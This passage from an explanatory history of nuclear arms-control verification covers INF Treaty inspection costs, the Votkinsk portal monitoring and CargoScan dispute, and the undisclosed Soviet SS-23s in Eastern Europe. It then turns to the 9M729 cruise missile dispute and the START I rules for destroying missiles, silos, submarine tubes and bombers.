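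The actual budget was much smaller. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on the Fiscal Year 1989 Evaluation* (1989) puts the agency's operation and maintenance budget that year at $40 million and its staff at about 200. Harahan records 241 staff in 1990 and 517 in 1991, after the agency began preparing for START and other treaties.

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated that each elimination inspection at a Soviet site would cost $150,000 to $240,000, including transport. It assumed that 10 to 15 Americans would spend 21 days on the inspection, doubled that time to allow for preparation, debriefing and rest, and budgeted $250 a day for each person.

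These figures allow three rough estimates of the cost per missile, in dollars of the time:

| Costs included | Total | Missiles | Cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office's estimate for watching all Soviet eliminations | $15–30 million | 1,846 Soviet | $8,000–16,000 |
| Its estimate for one inspection, multiplied by 129 teams | $19–31 million | 1,846 Soviet | $10,000–17,000 |
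| Three years of the agency's budget at the 1989 level | $120 million | 2,692 on both sides | $45,000 |

The last figure overstates the cost of watching a missile being destroyed, because the agency's budget also paid for checking the declared stocks, visiting closed bases, making short-notice inspections and keeping a permanent post at Votkinsk. But the budget did not cover everyone's pay. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Implementation* (1991) that the treaty's costs were hard to identify because agencies did not always record them separately. The available totals also left out the salaries of full-time military personnel and of everyone on temporary duty.

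The first two estimates are therefore closer to what it cost the United States to watch a Soviet missile being destroyed. Even they are somewhat high, because the same teams also watched the destruction of launchers and other equipment. The Congressional Budget Office's total comes to between $2,500 and $5,000 per item when divided among all 6,000 Soviet items.

Observing the Soviet eliminations accounted for only about a twentieth of the United States' one-time costs for compliance and inspection, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated at $300 million to $520 million. It estimated that eliminations at American bases would cost $55 million to $135 million, or roughly $65,000 to $160,000 a missile. This estimate appears to cover both burning and cutting the missiles and escorting the Soviet inspectors.

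### What a signed report proved

A signed report established that a particular item of the declared type had been at the site and that a crew had destroyed it by the agreed procedure in front of witnesses from both countries. The other country could then subtract the item from the declared stock without relying on the owner's word.

Destroying a missile also gave inspectors some evidence that it was real. A dummy filled with concrete might have had the right dimensions and perhaps the right weight, but it would not have burned or exploded like tonnes of solid propellant. When a crew cut up a liquid-fuelled missile, inspectors could see inside the tanks.

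The American negotiators had struggled to decide how much proof to demand. Glitman recalled that they would ask how to verify that missiles were really being destroyed, decide their proposal was inadequate, and devise something stricter. The next day they would find another loophole. He called this the "nightmare, dream" syndrome and said it left them paralyzed.

Each country also had to accept the same kinds of inspection it demanded of the other. At one point, the American proposals were so broad that Soviet inspectors could have insisted on visiting a Kellogg's factory that made Froot Loops. Glitman's team eventually settled for rules it knew were imperfect.

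Inspectors could go only to declared sites. Lajoie said he could report "with great certitude" what was happening at those places, but this was "only one view". He considered satellites and the other national technical means far more crucial because they could observe the rest of the Soviet Union. If Soviet officials had left 50 SS-20s out of the declaration and hidden them elsewhere, the American inspectors at Kapustin Yar would not have found them and would still have signed every report.

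## Could a country hide missiles or build new ones?

An undeclared missile could be an old one that a country had hidden or a new one built after the INF Treaty took effect. Under the treaty, resident inspectors at the factory gates watched for new production, while other inspectors and satellites looked for hidden stocks.

### Watching the factory gates

The plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled SS-20s from motors, canisters and other parts made elsewhere. It stopped making them under the INF Treaty but continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked much the same from outside. Lajoie said the second stage of the SS-25 was within six inches of being identical to that of the SS-20. American officials worried that the plant could hide an SS-20 inside a sleeve shaped like an SS-25 and ship it as a legal missile.

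The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors outside the plant for up to 13 years, but they could never go inside. According to Richter, every vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave through one gate, which had one railway line and one road. The plant could have only two other exits, and sensors monitored both. Soviet officials had to declare each large shipment in advance and state that it contained nothing banned.

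Five officers from Lajoie's agency ran the post, and most of the others were civilians employed by Hughes Technical Services. They patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter and worked in pairs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Everyone, including the nurse, took turns watching the gate in 12-hour shifts. The inspectors lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, which their hosts often refused.

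Sensors in the ground set off an alarm whenever a vehicle left the plant, and an infrared device traced the outline of each item for comparison with an SS-20. The inspectors stopped every missile railcar, measured it, went inside and measured the canister. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened. A crew moved the railcar into a special building and removed the canister's front dome, but the inspectors had trouble seeing past the third stage to the second, which they most wanted to measure.

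The United States therefore built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar to pass through. It could X-ray through the railcar, the canister and part of the missile, and the inspectors planned to use it on every missile that left the plant. Lajoie conceded that smuggling SS-20s out of the one Soviet plant with 30 Americans at the gate "may not be the most likely cheating scenario". The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by June 1989 officials had concluded that the United States sometimes used technological "overkill", although they thought a treaty on long-range missiles might need the same equipment.

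The Soviet post at Magna, Utah, was simpler. Inspectors there monitored a Hercules Corporation plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II and still made other motors. Hercules enclosed the relevant 185 acres with a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the fence each week. The inspectors weighed trucks and railcars but did not install an X-ray machine.

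Each country could watch only one plant in this way. The Soviet Union had built its SSC-X-4 cruise missiles at Sverdlovsk and its SS-23s at Petropavlovsk, in Kazakhstan. American teams visited both plants in July 1988 and confirmed that production had ended. No inspectors stayed to watch the gates, and the treaty's short-notice inspections did not cover missile factories. If either plant had resumed production, the United States would have had to detect it through satellites or other intelligence.

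### The railcars of March 1990

The most serious dispute at the gates was over CargoScan. According to Harahan's history (online copy, Federation of American Scientists), Soviet officials objected in late February 1990 over X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes that held the images. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to X-ray it, but Soviet officials had not yet accepted that the machine was ready for use. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where the inspectors watched it constantly.

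On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, had the railcar photographed, and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Two more missile railcars left later that day. The inspectors checked them by hand but could not X-ray them. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks they agreed on changes to the procedures, and CargoScan was in regular use by the end of March.

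Soviet Lieutenant Colonel P. Vladimirov defended his side in a May 1991 article translated by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. He wrote that, in trials, the size of the X-rayed area and the Americans' handling of the taped images had both differed from what the countries had agreed. Missiles would leave under the old rules until the Americans corrected this. The concern about the tapes was probably genuine, because they recorded the inside of a long-range missile that the INF Treaty did not limit.

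Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a "rare low point" in carrying out the treaty, and the American government later listed it as a violation. Even so, only two missiles left with neither an X-ray nor a look inside the canister, and the inspectors had measured both railcars.

### Searching for hidden stocks

Inspectors first checked the declared stocks in the baseline inspections of July and August 1988, when American teams visited 130 Soviet sites and Soviet teams visited 31 American ones. The declared figures mostly matched what the inspectors found, and the Soviet Union corrected some errors that summer. When a country later removed the missiles from a base, a closeout inspection confirmed that the base was empty.

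Each country could also make short-notice inspections, 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The inspectors gave 16 hours' notice before arriving. Once they had landed and named a site, the host had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving it and nine hours to get the inspectors there. By the middle of 1991, each country had used all 60 inspections it was allowed by then.

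The inspectors could choose only from the listed sites, so short-notice visits were most useful for checking that banned missiles had not returned to a former base. This was difficult at SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25, because a canister on a launcher there could have held either missile. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, and the SS-20 had three warheads while the SS-25 had one, so in the summer of 1989 an American team measured the neutrons from both types to establish a standard for telling them apart.

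After that, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, inspectors compared each canister's reading with the standard for the SS-25. If the two differed by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister, chosen at random, opened whatever its reading. This was a sensible addition because an SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed the neutron test.

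The treaty also made satellites more useful. Up to six times a year, each country could ask the other to put the missiles or launchers at one of its bases for mobile long-range missiles where satellites could see them. The host then had six hours to slide back the roofs of the launcher shelters and bring the missiles or launchers into the open. This arrangement was to last three years, or until a treaty on long-range weapons came into force.

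Satellites also led to a complaint about a site that was not on the Soviet list. In April 1990 the United States told the Soviet Union that it had seen two launch stands and four transport vehicles for SS-4 missiles near Kotovsk. Vladimirov wrote that the equipment was scrap that had been lying there since 1983. He said the vehicles had no wheels and the stands' upper frames were missing or cut. The Soviet side supplied photographs. If he was right, American analysts could identify discarded missile equipment at an undeclared site, but the United States didn't raise the matter until seven years after the equipment was left there.

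### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 239 declared SS-23s in October 1989, with American inspectors watching. A few months later, East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s of its own. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 missiles, 24 to each country, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviet declaration had omitted almost a quarter of the known SS-23s.

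American inspectors had been close to some of these missiles. The Soviet declaration listed six missile bases in East Germany and one in Czechoslovakia, and the baseline inspections covered all seven. But those were Soviet bases, and the inspectors had no right to look for missiles belonging to the East German or Czechoslovak army.

The two governments described the discovery differently. The American government said it first learned of the missiles from East Germany's announcement. Vladimirov wrote that the Americans had told Moscow in March 1990 that their national technical means had detected SS-23 equipment in East Germany. Both could be true if analysts went back to their satellite pictures after the announcement. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, described the affair as an intelligence failure in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990). He said the United States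 had "no inkling" of the missiles and would have stayed "totally in the dark" if Eastern Europe had not become more open.

Hyde also showed how little the United States had known about the size of the SS-23 stock. In 1988 the Pentagon estimated it at over 75 missiles. The Soviet Union declared 200 when it signed the treaty and 239 when the treaty took effect. Statements by East European officials then suggested as many as 100 more, but by September 1990 the estimate of these additional missiles was below 50. An inspector could check a declaration against the missiles at a base, but without a good independent estimate nobody in Washington could tell that the declared total was too low.

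The treaty required each country to eliminate "its" missiles, and the Soviet Union said the SS-23s belonged to three countries that were not parties to the treaty. It said it had delivered them between 1985 and 1987, before the treaty was signed, and had seen no need to mention them because they carried conventional warheads. The delivery dates mattered because the treaty banned further production for any purpose and required each country to destroy all the missiles it owned, so neither could give any away after signing.

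The United States was also open to criticism, because its negotiators had insisted on keeping West Germany's Pershing IAs out of the treaty. David Hafemeister, who worked on arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at the time, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005) that the Americans never asked whether the Soviet Union had similar arrangements with its allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershings. Hyde thought the comparison made Soviet conduct look worse, since Moscow had complained about West Germany's well-known missiles while concealing its own transfers.

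President Bush sent Congress a first report on the matter in February 1991. In his covering letter, he warned that anything short of full compliance would affect how his government judged future treaties (Bush, 1991, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*). A supplementary report in September found that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith, because its understandings with the three countries amounted to an undisclosed "program of cooperation". The term refers to an arrangement like the one covering West Germany's Pershings.

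The report also found that the Soviet Union had "probably violated" the elimination protocol. This charge was narrower than the accusation of bad faith and concerned the reentry vehicles associated with the East European missiles. The Soviet Union should have destroyed these vehicles once the arrangements ended, just as the United States had to destroy those for the West German Pershings. The report did not find that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty by leaving the missiles themselves with its allies.

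Germany destroyed the last of East Germany's SS-23s in November 1991, and the Czech Republic finished destroying its own in 1996. Slovakia and Bulgaria each still had fewer than ten in 1997 and gave money, the environment and national security as reasons for keeping them. By then the United States had secured the destruction of the connecting sections that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads. Slovakia destroyed its last SS-23s in 2000 and Bulgaria in 2002, outside the INF inspection system.

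### The 9M729

The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001. After that, each country had to rely on its own intelligence to check whether the other was still obeying the ban.

In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had broken the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. The department did not publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, Russia probably began developing the missile by the mid-2000s, American intelligence had noticed suspicious activity by 2008, and officials began mentioning it to members of Congress in late 2011.

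Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that he thought Russia had disguised the tests by using two kinds of launcher. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile of banned range. Russia apparently began deploying it in December 2016.

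Russia denied this throughout, and for years it would not acknowledge the missile. After the United States published the missile's name, Russian officials said the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a permitted short-range system. They said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty, saying that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

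The treaty's Special Verification Commission, where the two countries discussed compliance, met in 2016 and 2017 without settling either complaint. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range, if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not be converted. American officials refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure.

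Russia then showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, saying that the missile was longer than a permitted model only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. No NATO country sent anyone. The Americans objected that nobody could tell from the canister how far the missile flew. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty ended six months later.

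The old inspections would probably not have caught the 9M729 in development. Short-notice visits excluded missile factories and covered only sites listed for the missiles of the 1980s. At Votkinsk, inspectors examined only objects large enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage, and a cruise missile is much smaller. Inspectors also could not have determined the 9M729's range by measuring the missile, so the American case that it violated the treaty depended on tracking test flights from a distance.

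Inspections might have helped after the missile was deployed, if Russia had based it at a former INF site. They could also have made the dispute easier to settle. Richter points out that by 2014 the two countries had no shared, up-to-date data for checking a disputed missile. In the late 1980s they had measured each other's missiles and signed the results. A similar record for newer cruise missiles would have given the commission firmer evidence to discuss than a canister on display.

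### What could inspection add?

Some critics had argued from the start that the public expected too much of inspectors. In January 1988, as the Senate prepared to consider the treaty, Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the government's arms control agency, called the inspection provisions "oversold" in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. He imagined a satellite picture that raised suspicions and an inspection that found nothing. American officials could conclude either that the Soviet Union was obeying the treaty or that it had hidden the evidence, and their conclusion would depend on how much they already trusted the Soviets.

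Halsted thought a lack of motive would prevent cheating better than inspectors could. The Soviet Union could openly build the SS-25, which could hit every target the SS-20 had covered. His argument fits what is known about the SS-20, since the American government's 1993 list of violations included no secret stock of them. It fits the SS-23 less well, because the Soviet Union concealed 72 of them despite their modest military value, and its reputation suffered when they were discovered.

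Hyde was also sceptical of inspection, but he distrusted the Soviet Union, whereas Halsted considered its record on treaties quite good. Hyde believed that missiles were becoming smaller and more mobile and that Soviet deception was improving. He thought inspectors could make up for only a little of the information lost, and he wanted the United States to be warier of signing such treaties. Halsted supported the treaty and wanted it to rely more on satellites and consultation.

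The case for inspectors had always allowed for their missing some things. *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a 1983 study for the Pentagon by Baker, Hart and Doherty, argued that inspection could supplement satellites by clearing up ambiguities, deterring cheating and sometimes detecting it. It warned that although inspectors would be more useful the more they could see, the United States and its allies might not accept that much access themselves.

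Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate that verification was effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Hafemeister judged that the six lesser Soviet violations, including the CargoScan dispute, were far from militarily significant and were mostly sloppiness or disagreements over procedure. The 9M729 is harder to judge by Nitze's standard. American intelligence detected signs of it about eight years before Russia deployed it, which was ample warning, but neither diplomacy nor the threat of a response stopped the deployment.

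The deterrent effect of inspections is hard to measure, because a decision not to build a missile leaves no evidence. The best argument that they deterred cheating comes from the Votkinsk plant. With American inspectors at the gate, the Soviet Union could not easily have resumed assembling SS-20s there, where it already had the workers and equipment. It would probably have needed a second assembly plant, hidden from satellites, to make a missile whose targets the SS-25 could already reach.

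## How did START I let satellites confirm destruction?

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors attended the destruction of every type of missile and launcher. START I also covered silos, missile submarines and heavy bombers, and relied on satellites for much of the checking. Inspectors watched the destruction of mobile missiles and their launchers, but each country used satellites to confirm the destruction of silos and submarine tubes. For bombers, each country could use both inspectors and satellites.

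The two presidents signed the rules with the treaty on 31 July 1991, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* reproduces them. *START I*, an article-by-article legal analysis, gives the American side's understanding of the reasons for many of them. It explains that the treaty gave inspectors no right to attend silo eliminations because satellites could follow the whole process.

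| Item | Who checked | When it stopped counting | Time allowed for the work | Display period afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile | Inspectors | After the last step | No limit | None |
| Mobile launcher | Inspectors | After the last step | No limit | None |
| Silo | Satellites | Once the door was gone and the silo dug out or blown up | 180 days | 90 days |
| Submarine tubes | Satellites | Once the hatches and the covering around them were off | 270 days to remove the missile section, 180 days to remove the tubes | At least 10 days if only the tubes were removed |
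| Heavy bomber | Satellites, and inspectors if the other country wished | Once the tail was off | 60 days | 90 days, or until inspectors confirmed the result |

This division of labour suited the weapons. A silo cannot move, and the other country already had its coordinates, so analysts only had to compare pictures of the same spot. A mobile missile was kept inside a canister, so a satellite might have photographed the canister blowing up but could not have shown what was in it.

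### Mobile missiles

A country eliminating a mobile ICBM had to bring the missile to a listed elimination site and give at least 30 days' notice. Before the inspectors arrived, the country had to remove the reentry vehicles. It could also remove the guidance electronics and the decoys and other devices that help warheads get past defences. It did not have to destroy any of these parts.

The inspectors then measured the missile and its canister and read the missile's unique identifier, a number that distinguished it from others of the same type. Soviet negotiators repeated their argument from the INF inspections that solid-fuel missiles were dangerous outside their climate-controlled canisters. According to the *START I* analysis, they also insisted as a matter of principle that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile. The resulting compromise let the missile stay inside if the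 inspectors could identify it there. Otherwise, the owner had to help by letting them look through maintenance hatches, cutting viewing holes or, if necessary, taking the missile out.

Crews destroyed the missile much as they had under the INF Treaty. They burned or blew up the stages, then crushed, flattened, halved or blew up the remains, along with the front section and the mechanism that releases the warheads.

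The owner could remove the propellant beforehand, but only by a method that destroyed it, such as liquefying it. Both countries stated that they bonded propellant to the motor casing and did not use removable cartridges. This mattered because a crew could have moved a cartridge from a condemned missile to another one.

The owner could crush, flatten, explode or cut the canister. To cut a canister built in segments, the owner had to cut through every segment, away from the assembly joints. A one-piece canister could be cut in half, or into three pieces if the two end pieces were each at least 1.5 metres long. Without that minimum, a crew could have cut a thin ring off each end and kept a nearly complete tube.

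The rules changed as crews gained experience. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* (1996) marks the amendments made by the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the treaty's members settled practical problems. The commission rewrote the clause on how far a country could take its missile apart before inspectors arrived. It also let the countries agree to destroy a type of missile in phases, some parts at a time.

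A country could also remove a mobile missile from the count by firing it in a flight test, which the other country confirmed by national technical means. The canister left behind could be refurbished and reused, or destroyed without inspectors present.

### Launchers that grew back

The START procedure for a road-mobile launcher was based on the INF procedure for the SS-20 launcher. Both required crews to cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle. START also required crews to cut the severed piece in half, and it prohibited anyone from later lengthening the chassis by welding, mounting or otherwise attaching anything to it.

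The *START I* analysis reports that Soviet crews welded sections back onto some SS-23 launcher vehicles after eliminating them under the INF Treaty. It gives no motive, which may have been innocent, since a longer chassis makes a more useful truck. But cutting the chassis was supposed to leave a lasting, measurable difference between an old launcher and a working one, and the welding removed that difference.

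START was more lenient in other respects. The INF Treaty had required crews to cut in half every component of the SS-20's erecting mechanism and each leveling support. START required them to cut in half only the framework that held and raised the missile, and the mountings that attached the mechanism and supports to the chassis. They had to remove the launch equipment but could keep it for other uses.

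The vehicle could also be reused for purposes consistent with the treaty. The analysis attributes this permission to a Soviet wish to put military equipment to productive economic use. The permission did not cover rail-mobile launchers or launchers built on trailers. Crews had to cut the railcar or trailer in half, away from the assembly joints.

The garages that sheltered mobile launchers at their bases were fixed structures, so satellites could help check them. As under the INF Treaty, the owner had to demolish the garages and destroy their foundations. The remains had to stay visible for 90 days or until inspectors had seen them, compared with six months under the INF Treaty.

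### Silos

Before work on a silo began, the owner had to move every missile, shipping container and piece of support equipment at least 1,000 metres away. According to the *START I* analysis, this rule was meant to reduce uncertainty for anyone watching by satellite, since a crane and a missile container next to an open silo could mean that a crew was either emptying or loading it.

The owner had already given 30 days' notice, so the other country knew where to look. The 180 days allowed for the work started when the crew opened or removed the silo door. The crew then had to get rid of the door and destroy the headworks, the structures at the top of the shaft, and the upper part of the shaft. It could dig them out to a depth of at least eight metres or blow them up to a depth of at least six. The protocol does not explain the difference, but an explosion would probably also have cracked the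 concrete below the crater.

The silo counted as holding a deployed missile until the crew finished this step, so the owner gained nothing by only opening the door.

After that, the crew could fill the remaining shaft up to the bottom of the crater and smooth the crater's sides so that nobody fell in. The crater had to stay open for 90 days after the work ended, which meant the site could be visible for up to 270 days in all.

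Much of a silo's shaft survived underground, because a silo has to be deep enough to hold a whole missile. To use the silo again, its owner would have had to clear out the fill, rebuild the upper part of the shaft and the headworks, and install a new door, all at coordinates the other country already had.

Other fixed launchers had lighter rules. A training silo could hold only a model missile and often stood close to other buildings, so the protocol didn't set a minimum depth for digging it up or blowing it up. At an open launch pad, the crew had to move the launch equipment and fuel tanks at least 1,000 metres away, then dig up or blow up a circle at least 20 metres across to a depth of two metres.

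The silos for the SS-18 heavy missile also had a timetable. The day before the treaty was signed, the Soviet negotiator, Youri Nazarkin, promised in a letter to his American counterpart, Linton Brooks, that the Soviet Union would cut its heavy missiles and their launchers by at least 22 a year and destroy the launchers by the silo procedure. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Early Exhibitions of Strategic Offensive Arms* includes the letter among the treaty's associated documents. At that rate, the 154 silos that had to be destroyed would take exactly seven years, the full period allowed by the treaty. The promise prevented the Soviet Union from leaving them all until the end, and it gave American analysts a minimum number of new craters to find each year.

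START controlled missiles of the types fired from silos and submarines by controlling their launchers. It did not limit how many of these missiles a country could store, so a country that destroyed a silo could move the missile from it to a warehouse. If the country chose to scrap the missile, it had to make it unusable and notify the other country, but the protocol did not require specific cuts or give inspectors a role in the work.

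### Submarine tubes

To destroy a missile submarine, a country had to bring it to a listed site, empty its launch tubes and open or remove their hatches. The submarine then had to stay where satellites could see it until the work was complete.

The tubes stopped counting toward the treaty's limits once the crew had removed all the hatches and the outer covering above the missile compartment. The rule was lenient, because the tubes could stay in the submarine for months afterward. But moving the submarine away or under a roof would have broken the treaty, and satellite images could show whether the missile compartment was still uncovered.

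If the crew cut the whole missile section out of the submarine, it had 270 days to finish. If it instead left the ends of the section in place, it had 180 days to remove the tubes, their reinforcement, and all of the hull and outer covering that the tubes passed through. In that case, it also had to cut each tube in half and leave the pieces in the open near the submarine until the work was over.

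American negotiators seem to have trusted the second method less. They got an assurance that Soviet crews would cut the hull well outside the outermost tubes. The submarine also had to stay on view for at least ten days after its owner announced that the work was finished. According to the *START I* analysis, the extra days were meant to stop a country from keeping the ribs of the missile compartment or starting to rebuild it before anyone had checked.

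The owner could then close up the hull and send the submarine back to sea. The replacement section could not have tubes, openings or reinforcement for ballistic missiles, and the rebuilt submarine had to look different from a missile submarine in satellite pictures. It could have vertical tubes, but none wide enough for the smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile its owner possessed. Narrower tubes could still hold cruise missiles, and conversion to a cruise missile submarine was one of the uses the rule was written to permit, according to the American analysis.

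### Bombers

Crews could begin by removing a bomber's engines and any equipment that was not part of the airframe, except whatever the other country needed to identify the aircraft. They then had to make three kinds of cut:

1. Cut the tail section off the fuselage, away from the assembly joints.
2. Separate the wings from the fuselage, at any point and by any method.
3. Cut the rest of the fuselage in two within the area where the wings had been attached, again away from the assembly joints.

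The protocol could allow the wings to be removed at their joints because the third cut severed the fuselage where the wings attached. Wings removed this way could in principle be bolted back onto an intact fuselage, but not onto a severed one.

A bomber stopped counting toward the treaty limits as soon as its tail was cut off. The owner then had 60 days to make the other cuts. The *START I* analysis says the deadline was meant to prevent a large buildup of aircraft that no longer counted but were not fully destroyed. After finishing, the owner notified the other country and had to leave the pieces in the open for 90 days.

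Satellite images could show that a bomber had been cut up but might not have shown what kind it was. START counted a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads if it was American and eight if it was Soviet, and counted other bombers as one. If the United States had cut up a bomber that counted as one warhead and reported it as one that counted as ten, it would have received credit for removing nine warheads it still had.

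Each country could send inspectors to confirm the type of a bomber equipped for cruise missiles before the cutting began. The inspectors then left. According to the analysis, the cutting took too long for them to wait, and satellites could follow the rest once the type was known.

Inspectors could examine other bombers after they had been cut up, and could do the same for cruise-missile bombers they had not inspected at the start. They had 90 days to do so, the same period that the pieces had to stay on display. If they confirmed that the bomber had been destroyed, the owner could clear the pieces away at once. An inspection at the start did not shorten the display, because the inspectors had seen only an intact aircraft and satellites still had to confirm its destruction.

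Converting a bomber to a role that the treaty limited less strictly required closer inspection, because most of the changes were in the weapons bays and the attachment points under the wings. Before the owner could fly a converted bomber, it had to stay at a viewing site for up to 20 days, where inspectors could examine it. The treaty had no procedure for adding cruise missiles to a bomber that had never carried them. According to the analysis, "there is no cheating scenario that makes sense in this situation", because the change would have made the aircraft count for more.

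A country could also convert an old bomber for training ground crews. It had to remove at least a third of each wing, or the entire vertical fin, and leave the aircraft on view for 90 days. When it no longer needed the aircraft for training, it had to cut it up like any other bomber.

### The B-52s at Davis-Monthan

The largest American use of the bomber procedure was at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, where the Air Force had also sawn up its INF cruise missiles. According to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in nuclear history*, officials authorized on 24 June 1993 the destruction of 365 B-52s there, and work began that August.

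Crews first stripped each aircraft of everything usable. A crane 120 feet tall then dropped a 13,000-pound steel blade on it four times, making only the cuts the protocol required: one to remove the tail, two to remove the wings and one through the middle of the fuselage. The whole programme would have needed 1,460 cuts.

The Air Force left the five pieces of each bomber in place for three months so that Russian satellites could photograph them. This required little more than space in the desert, and the Air Force then sold the pieces for scrap.

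The Air Force began cutting 16 months before START I entered into force. When the two countries signed the treaty, they also agreed that some steps could be taken early. Each would exhibit its weapons to the other's inspectors within 240 days of signature, with up to 15 inspectors at each exhibition, under an agreement published by the U.S. State Department. Two letters described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation* also allowed early photograph exchanges and engineering surveys of sites.

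Those arrangements prepared for inspections and did not deal with destroying bombers. The United States seems to have started cutting up bombers on its own initiative, expecting Russia to accept the results. It needed no permission to scrap its own aircraft, but Russia might later have questioned whether the bombers were really gone. The Air Force reduced that risk by making the cuts the treaty described and leaving the wreckage out for the full display period. Russia could also compare its satellite images with American figures for September 1990.

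By late 1996 the United States had moved every bomber it planned to dismantle to the elimination site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996). Its declared total had fallen from 574 bombers in 1990 to 327, a drop of 247. That is well short of 365, probably because many B-52s had not yet been cut up. Retired bombers parked in the desert still counted toward the total until their tails were cut off.

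A few B-52s lasted into the next treaty, New START, which required only one cut and a shorter display. The Congressional Research Service calls the treaty's elimination rules "far less demanding". A photograph in Air Force Global Strike Command's *The final elimination of a B-52G* shows a crew separating the bomber's tail from its fuselage in December 2013.

### Weapons the protocol did not fit

The protocol specified cuts to particular parts, so it could not be applied to a weapon that lacked them. The B-2, then the newest American bomber, is a flying wing with no tail section, so it could not be given the cut that removed a bomber from the treaty's count. The protocol also had no instructions for destroying a mobile missile with a liquid-fuelled main engine in one of its stages.

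The negotiators knew about both gaps and agreed in a separate statement that neither country would eliminate such weapons until the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had settled on a procedure. Until then, each weapon would still count toward the treaty's limits. This protected each country from a method the other might improvise, and it was a minor restriction for the United States, which had no reason to scrap a bomber it was only beginning to build.

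The commission could make technical changes to the protocol without formally amending the treaty, as long as they did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. This was useful because the rules were detailed enough to specify the length of a piece of pipe.

### Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

The Soviet Union broke up less than five months after it signed START I, leaving strategic weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia. All four countries joined the treaty. They and the United States exchanged data twice a year on the number, type and location of their weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998).

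Ukraine had inherited 176 missiles in silos, Kazakhstan 104 SS-18s in silos, and Belarus 81 mobile SS-25s. The three governments agreed to give up all of them but were short of money to destroy silos and bombers. In November 1991 Congress had allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its budget to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the law, and the effort became known as the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. It supplied equipment and paid contractors to carry out eliminations that START I required.

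Each weapon's fate depended largely on whether it could be moved. Kazakhstan's SS-18s went to Russia, and crews destroyed the empty silos in place. Ukraine destroyed its last silo in October 2001. It had also inherited about 40 heavy bombers. It gave 11 to Russia in part payment for natural gas, and crews cut up most of the others with American funding.

Belarus had no silos. By November 1996, all its SS-25s and their launchers had gone to Russia, where they remained subject to the treaty. Their departure reduced the number of nuclear-armed countries but not the number of missiles. The fixed launch positions stayed in Belarus, and the United States helped pay to demolish them until 1997, when it cut off the aid over Belarus's human rights record.

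The reductions were well ahead of schedule by then. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives these totals from before the cuts and from the data published in October 1996:

| Weapon | US, 1990 | US, 1996 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Four successor states, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,000 | 800 | 1,398 | 966 |
| SLBMs | 672 | 480 | 940 | 664 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 327 | 162 | 130 |
| Total | 2,246 | 1,607 | 2,500 | 1,760 |

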